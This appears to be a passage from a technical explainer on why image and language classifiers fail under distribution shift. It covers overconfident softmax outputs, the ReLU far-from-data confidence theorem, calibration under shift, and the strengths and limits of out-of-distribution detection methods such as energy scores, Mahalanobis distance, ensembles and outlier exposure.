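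The drop between hospitals was less consistent than this case suggests. Networks did clearly better on X-rays from the hospitals where they were trained in only three of the study's five comparisons, and both single-hospital networks did about as well on X-rays from Indiana as on those from their own hospital. But Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, too few to detect a moderate drop. Labeling also differed between the three sites. Curators read the Indiana reports, while software extracted most of the labels at the other two, so some of the measured drop may reflect a difference in what counts as pneumonia.

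### Equally accurate classifiers that diverge

If more than one rule fits the training data, small accidents of training might decide which one the classifier learns. D'Amour and colleagues tested this by training the same network on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. All 50 copies had almost the same accuracy on the standard test. They also trained 30 copies of a larger network that started from weights learned on 300 million images. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in parentheses. ObjectNet is a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

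| Test images | 50 networks trained on ImageNet | 30 larger networks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The 50 networks' scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on standard ones. A network's score on standard images was a poor guide to its score on pixelated ones. Pairs of these networks gave different labels to 16% of the standard images and 51% of the ObjectNet ones. D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in ten copies of a classifier that looks for eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' scores varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard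 test.

These results show that a standard test score cannot identify which rule a network has learned. But chance explains little of the failure. Pixelation lowered the accuracy of the 50 networks by an average of 56 percentage points, while two networks typically differed by only a few points. Nearly all of the loss was common to every network, so it must come from the data, architecture and training procedure they shared. Retraining with another seed and keeping the best network would recover little of the lost accuracy.

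The larger networks were far more accurate on every kind of altered image. More data or greater size helped, but the copies still differed from one another.

### CLIP and its drawings

The best-known example in favor of large and varied training sets is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. One of its two networks turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the other does the same for a piece of text. OpenAI trained both networks on images from the web and their captions. In each batch, training adjusts the weights so that an image's embedding matches the embedding of its own caption better than those of the other images' captions.

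To use CLIP as a classifier, an operator writes a short phrase for each label, such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP computes an embedding for each phrase, multiplies it by the image's embedding number by number, and adds up the products. It then picks the label with the highest total. The operator can change the labels without retraining, but CLIP still picks from the labels it receives.

Networks trained on ImageNet photographs did badly on drawings, and CLIP did much better. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (Son, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of the smaller versions of CLIP, choosing among hundreds of labels, correctly labeled 57.9% of sketches and 64.3% of clip art, but only 12.1% of crude doodles. CLIP's training set came from the web and contains plenty of drawings, so the results on sketches and clip art don't by themselves show that it generalizes to styles outside its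 training data, although many researchers took similar results as evidence that it does.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed renditions (drawings, paintings, clip art and the like) from the training data. CLIP's training set is not public, so they used LAION, an open collection of captioned web images, which had about 200 million images after they removed near-duplicates. They sorted thousands of images by hand into natural images, renditions and ambiguous cases, then trained classifiers to sort the rest. At least 7.9% of the collection, or 16 million images, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. An earlier attempt had removed only images that closely resembled the test images, which left more than 11 million renditions in place.

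They then trained CLIP from scratch on 57 million natural images and compared it with a copy trained on a random 57 million from the whole collection. They also removed stray photographs from the test sets of drawings. The copy trained only on natural images labeled 17.8% of the renditions correctly, while the copy trained on the random sample labeled 39.6% correctly. On photographs, they scored 39.7% and 37.0%, respectively.

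A random sample differs from a set of photographs by including many ambiguous images as well as drawings. To isolate the effect of renditions, Mayilvahanan and colleagues replaced 13 million of the photographs with them. Accuracy on renditions rose from 17.8% to 40.8%, and accuracy on photographs hardly changed. Most of CLIP's apparent success with unfamiliar styles therefore came from having seen those styles. Still, 17.8% is far above the less than 1% expected from random guessing among hundreds of labels, so CLIP had learned something about drawings from photographs, even if a few drawings that slipped through the filter also helped.

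We can only conjecture whether this holds for much larger training sets. The natural-only copies were about 40% as accurate as their counterparts on most rendition tests at every size from 4 million to 57 million images. That steady ratio is good evidence within that range, but the largest training sets are many times bigger.

Son and colleagues adjusted an existing CLIP model until it "forgot" several styles, which takes less computation than training a new model from scratch. Its accuracy on sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5%, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs also fell, from 54.2% to 48.8%. The method therefore removed more than the intended knowledge, which makes it weaker evidence than training from scratch. They also trained CLIP further on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other data sets. How unfamiliar the images were, by their measure, barely predicted the results (a correlation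 of −0.10), while how unfamiliar the labels were predicted them much better (−0.61).

### New combinations of class and style

Removing every drawing is a severe test. A more realistic training set has sketches of some things but not others, and the question is whether a classifier that has seen photographs of cats and dogs and sketches of cats can recognize a sketch of a dog. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained CLIP models on controlled mixtures to find out. They held back one group of classes in one style and always tested on that group. The training sets were of similar size. For sketches, the results were:

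| Training images | Accuracy on the held-back sketches |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs, plus sketches of other classes on the label list | 19.2% |
| Photographs and four other styles | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other classes on the label list | 28.1% |
| The same, but with sketches of classes not on the label list | 36.9% |
| Photographs and all styles, including sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

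Training on a variety of styles helps classifiers with styles that the training set lacks. Adding paintings, clip art and two other styles closed 43% of the gap between training on photographs alone and training on the same combinations that appear in the test. This is real generalization, since these models had been given no sketches from the data set, though sketches do resemble some of the added styles.

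Surprisingly, adding sketches of other classes slightly lowered accuracy. Kempf and colleagues suspected that when every training sketch belongs to one of certain classes, the classifier learns a shortcut and treats looking like a sketch as evidence for those classes. When they used sketches of things that were not possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%, closing about 70% of the gap, which fits their explanation. But even the most varied training sets produced poor results on crude doodles, which seem to share too few features with the other styles.

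### Leading models in late 2026

The leading models of late 2026 take images and text and answer in free text, so an operator can turn one into a classifier by listing the labels in a request. Earlier language models relied on many shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveyed cases in which the order of the answer options or an overlap in wording changed the answer, and reported that larger models of the time were no less prone to such shortcuts. In one case, GPT-4 could decode a simple letter-shift cipher at least half the time for the common shifts of 1, 3 or 13 places, but less than 3% of the time for any other shift.

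Models have since improved a great deal. SimpleBench is a test of everyday reasoning and trick questions. Its makers long advertised that ordinary people outperform every model, but they have now crossed out that claim. The human score of 83.7% came from only nine participants.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on simple mistakes. It has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, and questions in the same family differ only in details such as names, order or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The top five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. A stricter score counts a family only if the model gets all four questions right on four tries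 each, or 16 correct answers in a row. On that score, the five ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 85.8%.

Some of this gap arises because 16 answers offer more chances to fail than one. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, had a 97.8% chance of answering a question correctly on one try, a 97.5% chance of being right on all four tries, and a 97.9% chance of being right at least once in four. These figures are so close that the model must get nearly every question either always right or always wrong. Its family score was 92.4% because it missed about a dozen questions scattered over some ten families. It could usually answer the other questions in those families correctly every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right, and half from answers that varied between tries.

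Different models also tended to fail on the same question. In one family of four questions about spatial relations, which human reviewers considered equivalent, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. It produced 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three together produced 11. About 73% of all wrong answers were errors of visual perception. In another 8%, the model answered a familiar version of the question, such as a well-known riddle, and missed the detail that made this one different, which looks much like labeling a cow on a beach by its background.

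Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the scores understate how reliable these models are on everyday requests. People scored 90.8% on a single try at the original question of each family, but nobody measured how consistent they would be over 16 answers. Among the broad categories, people were most accurate on questions about images, where the models were weakest.

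It is hard to tell how much of the progress since 2018 comes from better generalization and how much from wider coverage. Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders cannot remove the drawings from a leading model's training set and retrain it. In the CLIP experiments, coverage accounted for more than half of the difference on drawings, but variety also produced some transfer to styles missing from the training data. Wider coverage is a real gain for anyone who needs sketches labeled correctly. But a high score on sketches that resemble the training data is weak evidence of how well a model will label kinds of input that nobody thought to collect.

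## Why a wrong label comes with high confidence

Softmax confidence measures how much better one label fits an input than the others do, not whether any label fits it well. Because softmax uses only the differences between scores, an input that fits every label badly, but one slightly less badly, can get the same confidence as an input that fits one label well. If a network labels the airplane "dog" with 97% confidence, the picture scored much higher as a dog than as a cat, but it may still be very unlike both.

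In the two-class example, the scores for A and B differ by 2x. At x = 10 the difference is 20, and the probability of B is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-20}} \approx 1 - 2 \times 10^{-9}$$

Yet this input lies nine standard deviations above the center of class B, and only about one in 10¹⁹ members of B lies that far above it. The input is eleven standard deviations from the center of class A, so its density under A is about 485 million times lower than under B. Softmax depends only on the ratio of the two densities, so its output doesn't show that both are almost zero.

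The answer is correct if every input is an A or a B. But suppose one input in a million comes from a third source, whose inputs are spread evenly between −20 and 20. Then an input at x = 10 almost certainly comes from that source, and the true probability of B is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. A training set of only As and Bs gives no information about whether such a source exists.

Hendrycks and Gimpel pointed out that a modest lead in the scores is also enough to produce high confidence, because the exponential function grows so fast. With ten labels, if one score is 7 higher than the other nine, which are equal, its label gets a probability of 99.2%. Training tends to widen such leads, because the loss never reaches zero and the weights can keep growing after the network labels every training example correctly. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) found that models are better calibrated early in training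 and become overconfident as it continues.

### Confidence far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that the two-class example is typical of a large family of deep networks that use rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

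For any given input, some of the units output zero and the rest pass their number on. As long as this pattern stays the same, the network only multiplies and adds, so each label's score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A network has finitely many units and therefore finitely many patterns, which divide the input space into finitely many regions. In each region the scores are

$$f(x) = Vx + b$$

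where V has one row of weights for each label and b has one constant for each label. Both differ from region to region.

Now multiply an input x by a growing factor t, which moves it away from the origin along a straight line. Each region is convex, so the line cannot leave a region and later return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, the difference between the scores of labels k and j is

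$$t\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (b_k - b_j)$$

where $v_k$ is the row of V for label k. The first term grows in proportion to t, while the second stays fixed.

The theorem has one condition, that no region gives two labels identical rows of weights. Under this condition, for almost every x and any ε > 0, there is a factor t and a label k such that

$$\frac{e^{f_k(tx)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(tx)}} \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

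and the confidence approaches 1 as t grows. "Almost every" leaves out the rare directions in which two labels tie for the lead. The condition is there because two labels with identical rows would keep a constant difference however far the input moved. Hein and colleagues consider it very weak, since a normally trained network would hardly ever violate it.

Temperature scaling, a common method for correcting overconfidence, does not prevent this. It divides every score by the same number T, which the developer chooses on held-out examples so that confidence matches accuracy there. The differences between scores grow more slowly, but still without limit. With T = 5, the confidence at x = 10 in the two-class example falls to 98.2%, but at x = 50 it rises to 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹. A classifier that declined to label low-confidence inputs would still label these. *On Mixup Training* (2019) compared temperature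 scaling with training on blends of pairs of images. The temperature-scaled network was more cautious than the one trained on blends when shown photographs from unseen classes, but noticeably more overconfident on random noise.

Radial-basis-function (RBF) networks behave differently, because they score an input by its distance from stored examples:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l w_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

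Here $x_l$ is a training example, $w_{kl}$ is its weight for label k, and γ sets how quickly its influence fades with distance. Far from every example, all the scores approach zero, so softmax gives each of the K labels a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues proved that every label's probability is within ε of 1/K if the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{W}{\ln(1 + K\varepsilon)}$$

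where W is the largest total difference between two labels' weights. With two labels, γ = 0.5 and W = 20, confidence is within one percentage point of 50% for any input more than about 3.7 from every example. Hein and colleagues call a similar guarantee for ordinary neural networks a very important open problem. Copying the RBF design would not be enough for photographs, since ordinary new photographs can also be far from every training image when distance is a matter of raw pixels.

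Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because it requires inputs that can grow without bound and the brightness of a pixel lies between 0 and 1. They therefore tested the construction in practice by multiplying images of random noise by a growing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the median factor was 8.1. They then lowered every value above 1 to 1, which made the results valid images again. Across four data sets, ordinary networks still had more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of these images. Valid images can therefore produce the same kind of error, though this experiment doesn't measure how often the inputs that people actually send to a classifier will.

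### Training for low confidence on noise

Hendrycks and Gimpel reported in 2016 that a network trained on handwritten digits had a mean confidence of 91% on random noise. An obvious remedy is to include noise in the training set. Hein and colleagues filled half of each batch with noise images and added a loss term that is lowest when the network gives every label the same probability. In a stronger version, they searched for the small changes to each noise image that raised confidence most, then trained on the altered image.

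The table gives mean confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The lowest possible value is 10%, because there are ten labels.

| Test images | Ordinary training | With noise | With altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar classes) | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 other classes) | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
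| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

Noise training worked almost perfectly on the kind of noise the network was trained on, and it also worked on images of house numbers. It had no effect on the harder case, CIFAR-100, which contains ordinary photographs of things outside the CIFAR-10 classes and is the most similar to what a deployed classifier will receive. The error rate on CIFAR-10 barely changed.

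Cheon and Paik (2024), in *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, warm up a network with random noise before the real training starts. They argue that overconfidence comes partly from the random starting weights, which make a network far too confident before it has learned anything. The journal version is *Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration* (2026). According to *When AI Should Say 'I Don't Know'*, an asiae.co.kr news report on the work, networks with the warm-up were clearly better at lowering their confidence on data they had not learned.

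### Why confidence often falls anyway

Under ordinary training, mean confidence was lower on house numbers, CIFAR-100 and plain noise than on familiar images. The theorem does not imply this result. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) tries to explain it and argues that pictures of low-dimensional examples, like the two-class one, give misleading intuitions about deep networks.

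Let z be the list of features that reaches a deep network's last layer, and $w_i$ the list of weights for label i. Leaving out the constants, that label's score is

$$w_i \cdot z = \lVert w_i \rVert\, \lVert z \rVert \cos\theta_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows. The earlier layers have learned to detect whatever distinguishes the training classes. An unfamiliar image usually has little of that, so its features are weak and $\lVert z \rVert$ is small, which shrinks all the differences between scores just as a high temperature would. The features may also occur in an unusual combination, which points in no label's direction. In one example, Pearce and colleagues trained a network on three of the digits. Six digit images had feature lengths between 8.1 and 10.0 and confidence of practically 100%. Four pictures of clothing had lengths between 1.3 and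 3.9 and confidence between 56% and 99%.

The arrangement of the weights also matters. Trained networks spread the weight arrows for their labels at roughly equal angles, which leaves plenty of room between them for low-confidence inputs. Pearce and colleagues froze the arrows in worse arrangements and trained the rest of the network as usual. Accuracy on digits stayed above 99%, but the chance that a random digit got higher confidence than a random picture of clothing fell from about 99% to between 70% and 74%.

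This explanation is compatible with the theorem. Multiplying an image by a large factor also multiplies its features, which raises confidence, but an unfamiliar image of ordinary brightness usually has weak features, so confidence falls.

A classifier's confidence can stay high on an unfamiliar input for two main reasons. In extrapolation, the input's features lie beyond those of the training images, where softmax gives even higher confidence. In feature overlap, they lie among those of the training images, so nothing computed from the features could distinguish the input from a training image. The cow on a beach is close to feature overlap, since its score of −3.7 is near the −4.6 of a typical training animal that is not a cow.

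Pearce and colleagues used five data sets to estimate the effect of each cause, treating each set in turn as familiar and the other four as unfamiliar. A familiar image ranked as less uncertain than an unfamiliar one 88.4% of the time. This rose to 92.6% with a measure of how typical the features were. They attributed the 4.2 points gained to extrapolation and some ambiguous training images, and the 7.4 points still missing to overlap.

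That ranking of the causes is less certain than it looks from the averages. CIFAR-100 lost 17.5 points to overlap, and without it the two causes are about equal, at 4.7 and 4.9 points. Extrapolation caused the larger loss on digits and clothing. The overlap figure also includes any loss caused by weaknesses in the measure of typicality. Still, overlap was clearly the larger problem on the three data sets of color photographs, and adjusting the final probabilities cannot fix it. Networks first trained on ImageNet lost almost nothing to either cause, though their test sets, such as satellite images, pets and flowers, look very different from one another.

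In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found a broader version of the same pattern. As inputs became less like the training data, the networks' probabilities drifted toward the shares of the classes in the training set, which are the best prediction possible without using the input. The signal from the input faded through the layers until the network's built-in constants dominated the output. The trend appeared on eight image and text data sets but not on adversarially altered inputs, and Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet specify when to rely on it.

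When a classifier's predictions for unfamiliar inputs drift toward each class's share of the training data, its confidence will be low only if the classes are about equally common. If 90% of a diagnostic tool's training cases were healthy, its prediction for an unusual scan would drift toward "healthy" with 90% confidence.

### Whether calibration survives a shift

A drop in confidence is useful only if it matches the drop in accuracy. In principle, a classifier that outputs the true probability at every input stays calibrated under covariate shift, because $p(y \mid x)$ has not changed. But many classifiers are calibrated only on average. Suppose the classifier from the day and night example outputs 91.5% confidence on every image. It is perfectly calibrated on the old source, where 10% of the images are taken at night, but it is right only 70.5% of the time on the new source, where 70%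 are.

Older networks showed much the same failure. In *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, Li and Hoiem trained a network to classify faces as male or female using only people aged 18 to 59. On other ages, its error rate rose from 2.8% to 14.7% and its expected calibration error from 0.013 to 0.109. Answers with at least 99% confidence were 12 times as likely to be wrong on these unfamiliar ages as on familiar ones. Temperature scaling removed 73% of the calibration error on familiar ages but only 20% on unfamiliar ones, because the temperature that suited the familiar faces was too low for the others. Combining temperature scaling with averaging ten networks removed 29% of the calibration error on unfamiliar ages.

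Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer image network designs were underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt, for example, was right 86.2% of the time with a calibration error of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an error of 0.038. On a second set of photographs, collected later by the same procedure, calibration error fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer designs and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

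This is partly because two errors cancel out. A shift usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, which can offset a network's initial underconfidence. Temperature scaling corrects that underconfidence on familiar images, so it is no longer there to offset the effect of a shift. The correction cut ConvNeXt's calibration error on familiar images to 0.016, but it raised the error of EVA, another of the newer designs, by 0.034 on the most heavily corrupted images. The newer designs' advantage also did not carry over to medical images. After further training on skin images, calibration error rose again as corruption made the networks less accurate. Hekler and colleagues suspect that the robustness on ImageNet came from earlier training on huge numbers of similar photographs.

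The most useful comparison for developers is probably *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* by Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025). They trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as new scanners, hospitals and regions. Classifiers that started from a large pretrained model were consistently better calibrated after a shift than those trained from scratch. For single classifiers, adding a few unrelated pictures of textures to the held-out examples used for temperature scaling also helped, even when the task was reading mammograms. The pictures probably raise the chosen temperature, which lowers confidence on all inputs. That would also explain why calibration on familiar images often got worse. Averaging several classifiers improved calibration further, but adding the texture pictures then tended to make calibration worse.

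Vision-language models now do fairly well on shifts of this kind. *M-PFT* (2026) tested one on four altered versions of ImageNet, including sketches and artistic renditions. Without further training, the model's calibration error averaged 0.039, and the best tuning method reduced it to 0.020. In all four sets, however, the correct label was among those the model could choose from.

### Language and vision-language models

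Developers can get a confidence score from a model that answers in words either by reading the probability of each word it produces or by prompting it for a number. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared these methods in two small models that chose among four names for a food in a photograph. One of them, Qwen2-VL-2B, was right 99% of the time on clear photographs and at least 87% of the time under heavy blur, compression or glare. In severe simulated darkness it was right 22% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, yet its stated confidence was still 87% and its word probabilities fell by only about 6 points. Temperature scaling raised the calibration error from 0.65 to 0.76, because the temperature that suited clear photographs increased confidence. The study tested two small models on only about 100 photographs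 per condition, so although it clearly shows the failure, it is weak evidence of how often larger models have it.

Larger models have failed in a more extreme case, when the image was missing. The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* reported on a Stanford study of models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which have since been superseded. Asked about images that nobody had supplied, the models described details and even offered medical diagnoses. Without the images, they kept 70% to 80% of their benchmark scores, so much of what those benchmarks measured did not depend on seeing the picture.

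*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that commercial models working with text alone were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Part of the cause is the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that this training harms calibration and that the chat format harms it further. Six open-weight models assigned up to 26% higher confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence without retraining.

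A question that nobody can answer is the closest thing in text to an input that fits no label. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 questions, which included unanswerable ones as well as spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic and word lookups. Each model was scored by the squared gap between its stated confidence and the outcome. Several reasonably accurate models scored worse than random guessing with suitably low confidence would have, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

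Developers can train models so that their stated confidence matches their accuracy more closely, and some of the improvement carries over to new subjects. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems and tested them on science and trivia questions. Calibration improved on both, but stated confidence still differed from accuracy on the trivia questions.

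## Whether a classifier can tell that no label fits

Low confidence is an unreliable warning that no label fits, so researchers have looked for better ones. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags inputs that do not come from the training distribution. A detector computes a score for each input, usually from an existing classifier's outputs or features, and flags the input if the score falls below a threshold. The operator then decides what to do with flagged inputs. One option is abstention, in which the system assigns no label and passes the input to a person or another system.

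### How researchers score a detector

Most benchmarks mix images from the training distribution with images of new classes, like the airplane, and report two numbers. The first is AUROC, the same measure that Zech and colleagues used for pneumonia. Here it is the probability that a random in-distribution input $X$ gets a higher score than a random OOD input $X'$, with ties counted as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(X) > s(X')\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(s(X) = s(X')\big)$$

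A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rate new inputs as more familiar than familiar ones.

The second number is FPR@95, where FPR stands for false positive rate. The tester sets the threshold so that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass, then measures the share of OOD inputs that also pass. These OOD inputs are false positives because "positive" here means in-distribution.

FPR@95 often makes a detector look worse than AUROC does. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to an FPR@95 of 43%, and even 0.97 corresponds to 16%.

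### How the main methods work

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed. It is just the classifier's confidence:

$$s(x) = \max_k p_k$$

The energy score uses the raw scores $o_k$ that go into softmax:

$$s(x) = \ln \sum_k e^{o_k}$$

The chicken image's scores of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 give an energy score of 2.57. Subtracting 5 from all three scores would lower the energy score to −2.43 but leave the softmax probabilities unchanged. The energy score therefore depends on the overall level of the scores, which softmax discards.

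The cross-entropy loss does not determine that level. In the two-class example, one classifier might score A and B as $-x$ and $x$, and another as $-(x+1)^2/2$ and $-(x-1)^2/2$. The difference between the two scores is 2x in both cases, so the classifiers have identical probabilities and identical losses on every training example. At the center of class B, their energy scores are 1.1 and 0.1. At x = 10 they are 10 and −40.5, so this remote input looks very familiar by the first classifier's energy score and very strange by the second's. Whether the energy score works therefore depends on which kind of solution the training reaches.

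Mahalanobis distance ignores the labels' scores and looks at the features $z$ that reach the last layer. It measures how far they lie from the nearest class average $\mu_c$:

$$s(x) = -\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the features vary within classes, so a difference in a direction where they vary little adds more to the distance. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. An input three units from the class average has a squared distance of 1 if it differs only in the first feature and 36 if it differs only in the second.

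An ensemble is a group of networks trained from different starting weights. Its members may agree on familiar inputs and disagree on strange ones. Entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction $\bar p$ splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \text{average of } H(p_m) + \text{disagreement}$$

If two networks both give two labels 50% each, the total uncertainty is 0.69, and none of it comes from disagreement between the networks. If one network gives 90% to the first label and the other gives 90% to the second, the total is still 0.69, but 0.37 of it comes from disagreement.

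Outlier exposure changes the training itself. The developer collects a set of outliers and adds a term to the loss that is lowest when the classifier gives every label the same probability on them:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\,\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\,\ell\big(f(x'), u\big)$$

Here $u$ stands for equal probabilities and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the new term. Hein and colleagues used this kind of training, with noise as the outliers. Outliers that fully represent the inputs a classifier will later receive are hard to find, so developers use a large and varied collection instead (*AP-OOD*, 2026).

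A developer can also add a "none of these" label and train it like any other class. The classifier then has a label for inputs that fit none of the others. A face search without such a label returns a match even for someone who is not in its database.

These scores can behave differently, as the two-class example shows when inputs from a third class, C, start to arrive. The table compares the classifier's confidence with the input's distance from the nearest class center.

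| Where class C lies | Confidence: AUROC | Confidence: FPR@95 | Distance: AUROC | Distance: FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around x = 6 (standard deviation 1) | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.04% |
| Around x = 0 (standard deviation 0.2) | 0.92 | 61% | 0.72 | 100% |
| In the same place as B | 0.50 | 95% | 0.50 | 95% |

Confidence fails completely at x = 6 because it rises with distance from the boundary. Distance from the centers fails at x = 0 because that point is one standard deviation from each, within the range of ordinary inputs. If C has the same distribution as B, no score based on x can work. An operator who does not know where C will appear cannot tell which score to use.

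### The argument that these methods answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that such failures are unavoidable for a detector built on an ordinary classifier. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A detector should estimate how likely it is that an input came from a different distribution.
2. A classifier trained on a fixed list of classes has reason to learn only the features that tell those classes apart.
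3. Confidence-based scores measure doubt about which label to choose. A familiar input can be ambiguous, and one label can fit an unfamiliar input much better than the others.
4. Distance-based scores measure how unusual an input's features are. An unfamiliar input can have ordinary features if the classifier never learned the ones that set it apart.
5. So some errors will remain however cleverly a developer computes the score.

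Their clearest test of the claim about features used a network trained on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, which labeled 95% of images of those classes correctly. They then showed it images of dogs. Its training hadn't required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and the dogs' features lay almost entirely among the cats'. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

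Li and colleagues tried to use confidence to separate photographs of new classes from ImageNet photographs to which people had assigned several correct labels, such as pictures of more than one object. The ImageNet photographs come from the training distribution, but networks are understandably unsure about them because more than one label is correct. This separation had an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks also made the opposite error and were about as confident on pictures of striped textures as on familiar photographs.

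Across 14 ImageNet models and three sets of unfamiliar images, the average FPR@95 was 66.5% for maximum softmax probability and above 60% for the related scores, including energy. With maximum softmax probability, the largest model, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on web images, still failed to flag 56% of one set of photographs of new classes. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another failed to flag at least 95% of sentence pairs from image captions and 83% to 88% of pairs from a question-answering collection. But the caption result is weak evidence against the method, because those pairs have the same three possible labels as the training data, and a model that labels them correctly doesn't need to flag them.

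Li and colleagues also estimated how much of the error comes from missing information. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real detector could do, and treated its remaining error as irreducible. This slightly overstates the irreducible error, since a nonlinear classifier might have done better. Irrelevant features were another large source of error for Mahalanobis distance. Keeping only the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set of unfamiliar images made the detector worse on others, so a developer would need to know which unfamiliar images to expect before choosing them.

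Modeling the training distribution directly does not avoid this problem. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar and new inputs follow bell curves centered at 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar curve flags values far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, centered far below 0, flags the highest values and has an AUROC of 0.92, the best possible, because the new inputs happen to be the ones that tend to have higher values.

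They make a similar objection to ensembles. With unlimited training data, no uncertainty about a model's weights remains, even though new classes still exist. In their experiment, detection got worse as the training set grew. But they varied only a single linear layer, and the data soon determine its weights. Deep networks can keep disagreeing about unfamiliar inputs even when they agree about familiar ones. Pairs of D'Amour and colleagues' networks, for example, disagreed on half of the ObjectNet photographs. The objection is therefore much weaker against ensembles of whole networks.

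Outlier exposure improved detection of most new classes in their tests, though not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. But training a small CIFAR-10 network to give low confidence on a wide range of outlier pictures also made it worse at labeling unusual pictures of the classes it was trained on. It lost more than 10% of its accuracy on shifted images of those classes, such as blurred copies and photographs from other collections. This was one small network with one outlier set, so the size of the loss may differ for others.

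The argument shows that a classifier's confidence and features can lack the information a detector needs, but not how often this happens. A network can separate cats from airplanes without learning features specific to dogs, but one that separates a thousand classes has to learn many features, and some of them will also help recognize inputs that belong to none of those classes.

### Teaching a "none of these" label

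Li and colleagues call adding a "none" label the most natural fix, and they tested it on a small scale. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "none", then showed it the other classes in CIFAR-100. The network correctly labeled bottles and cans "none", since they look like cups, but it failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

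A simple version of the network with three features shows why. The features are rows of keys, a furry body and a smooth upright shape. Each training image has a value of 1 for its label's feature and 0 for the other two. If the three labels are equally common, training raises each label's weight on its own feature and lowers its weights on the other two by half as much. Training continues until every label reaches 99% on its own examples.

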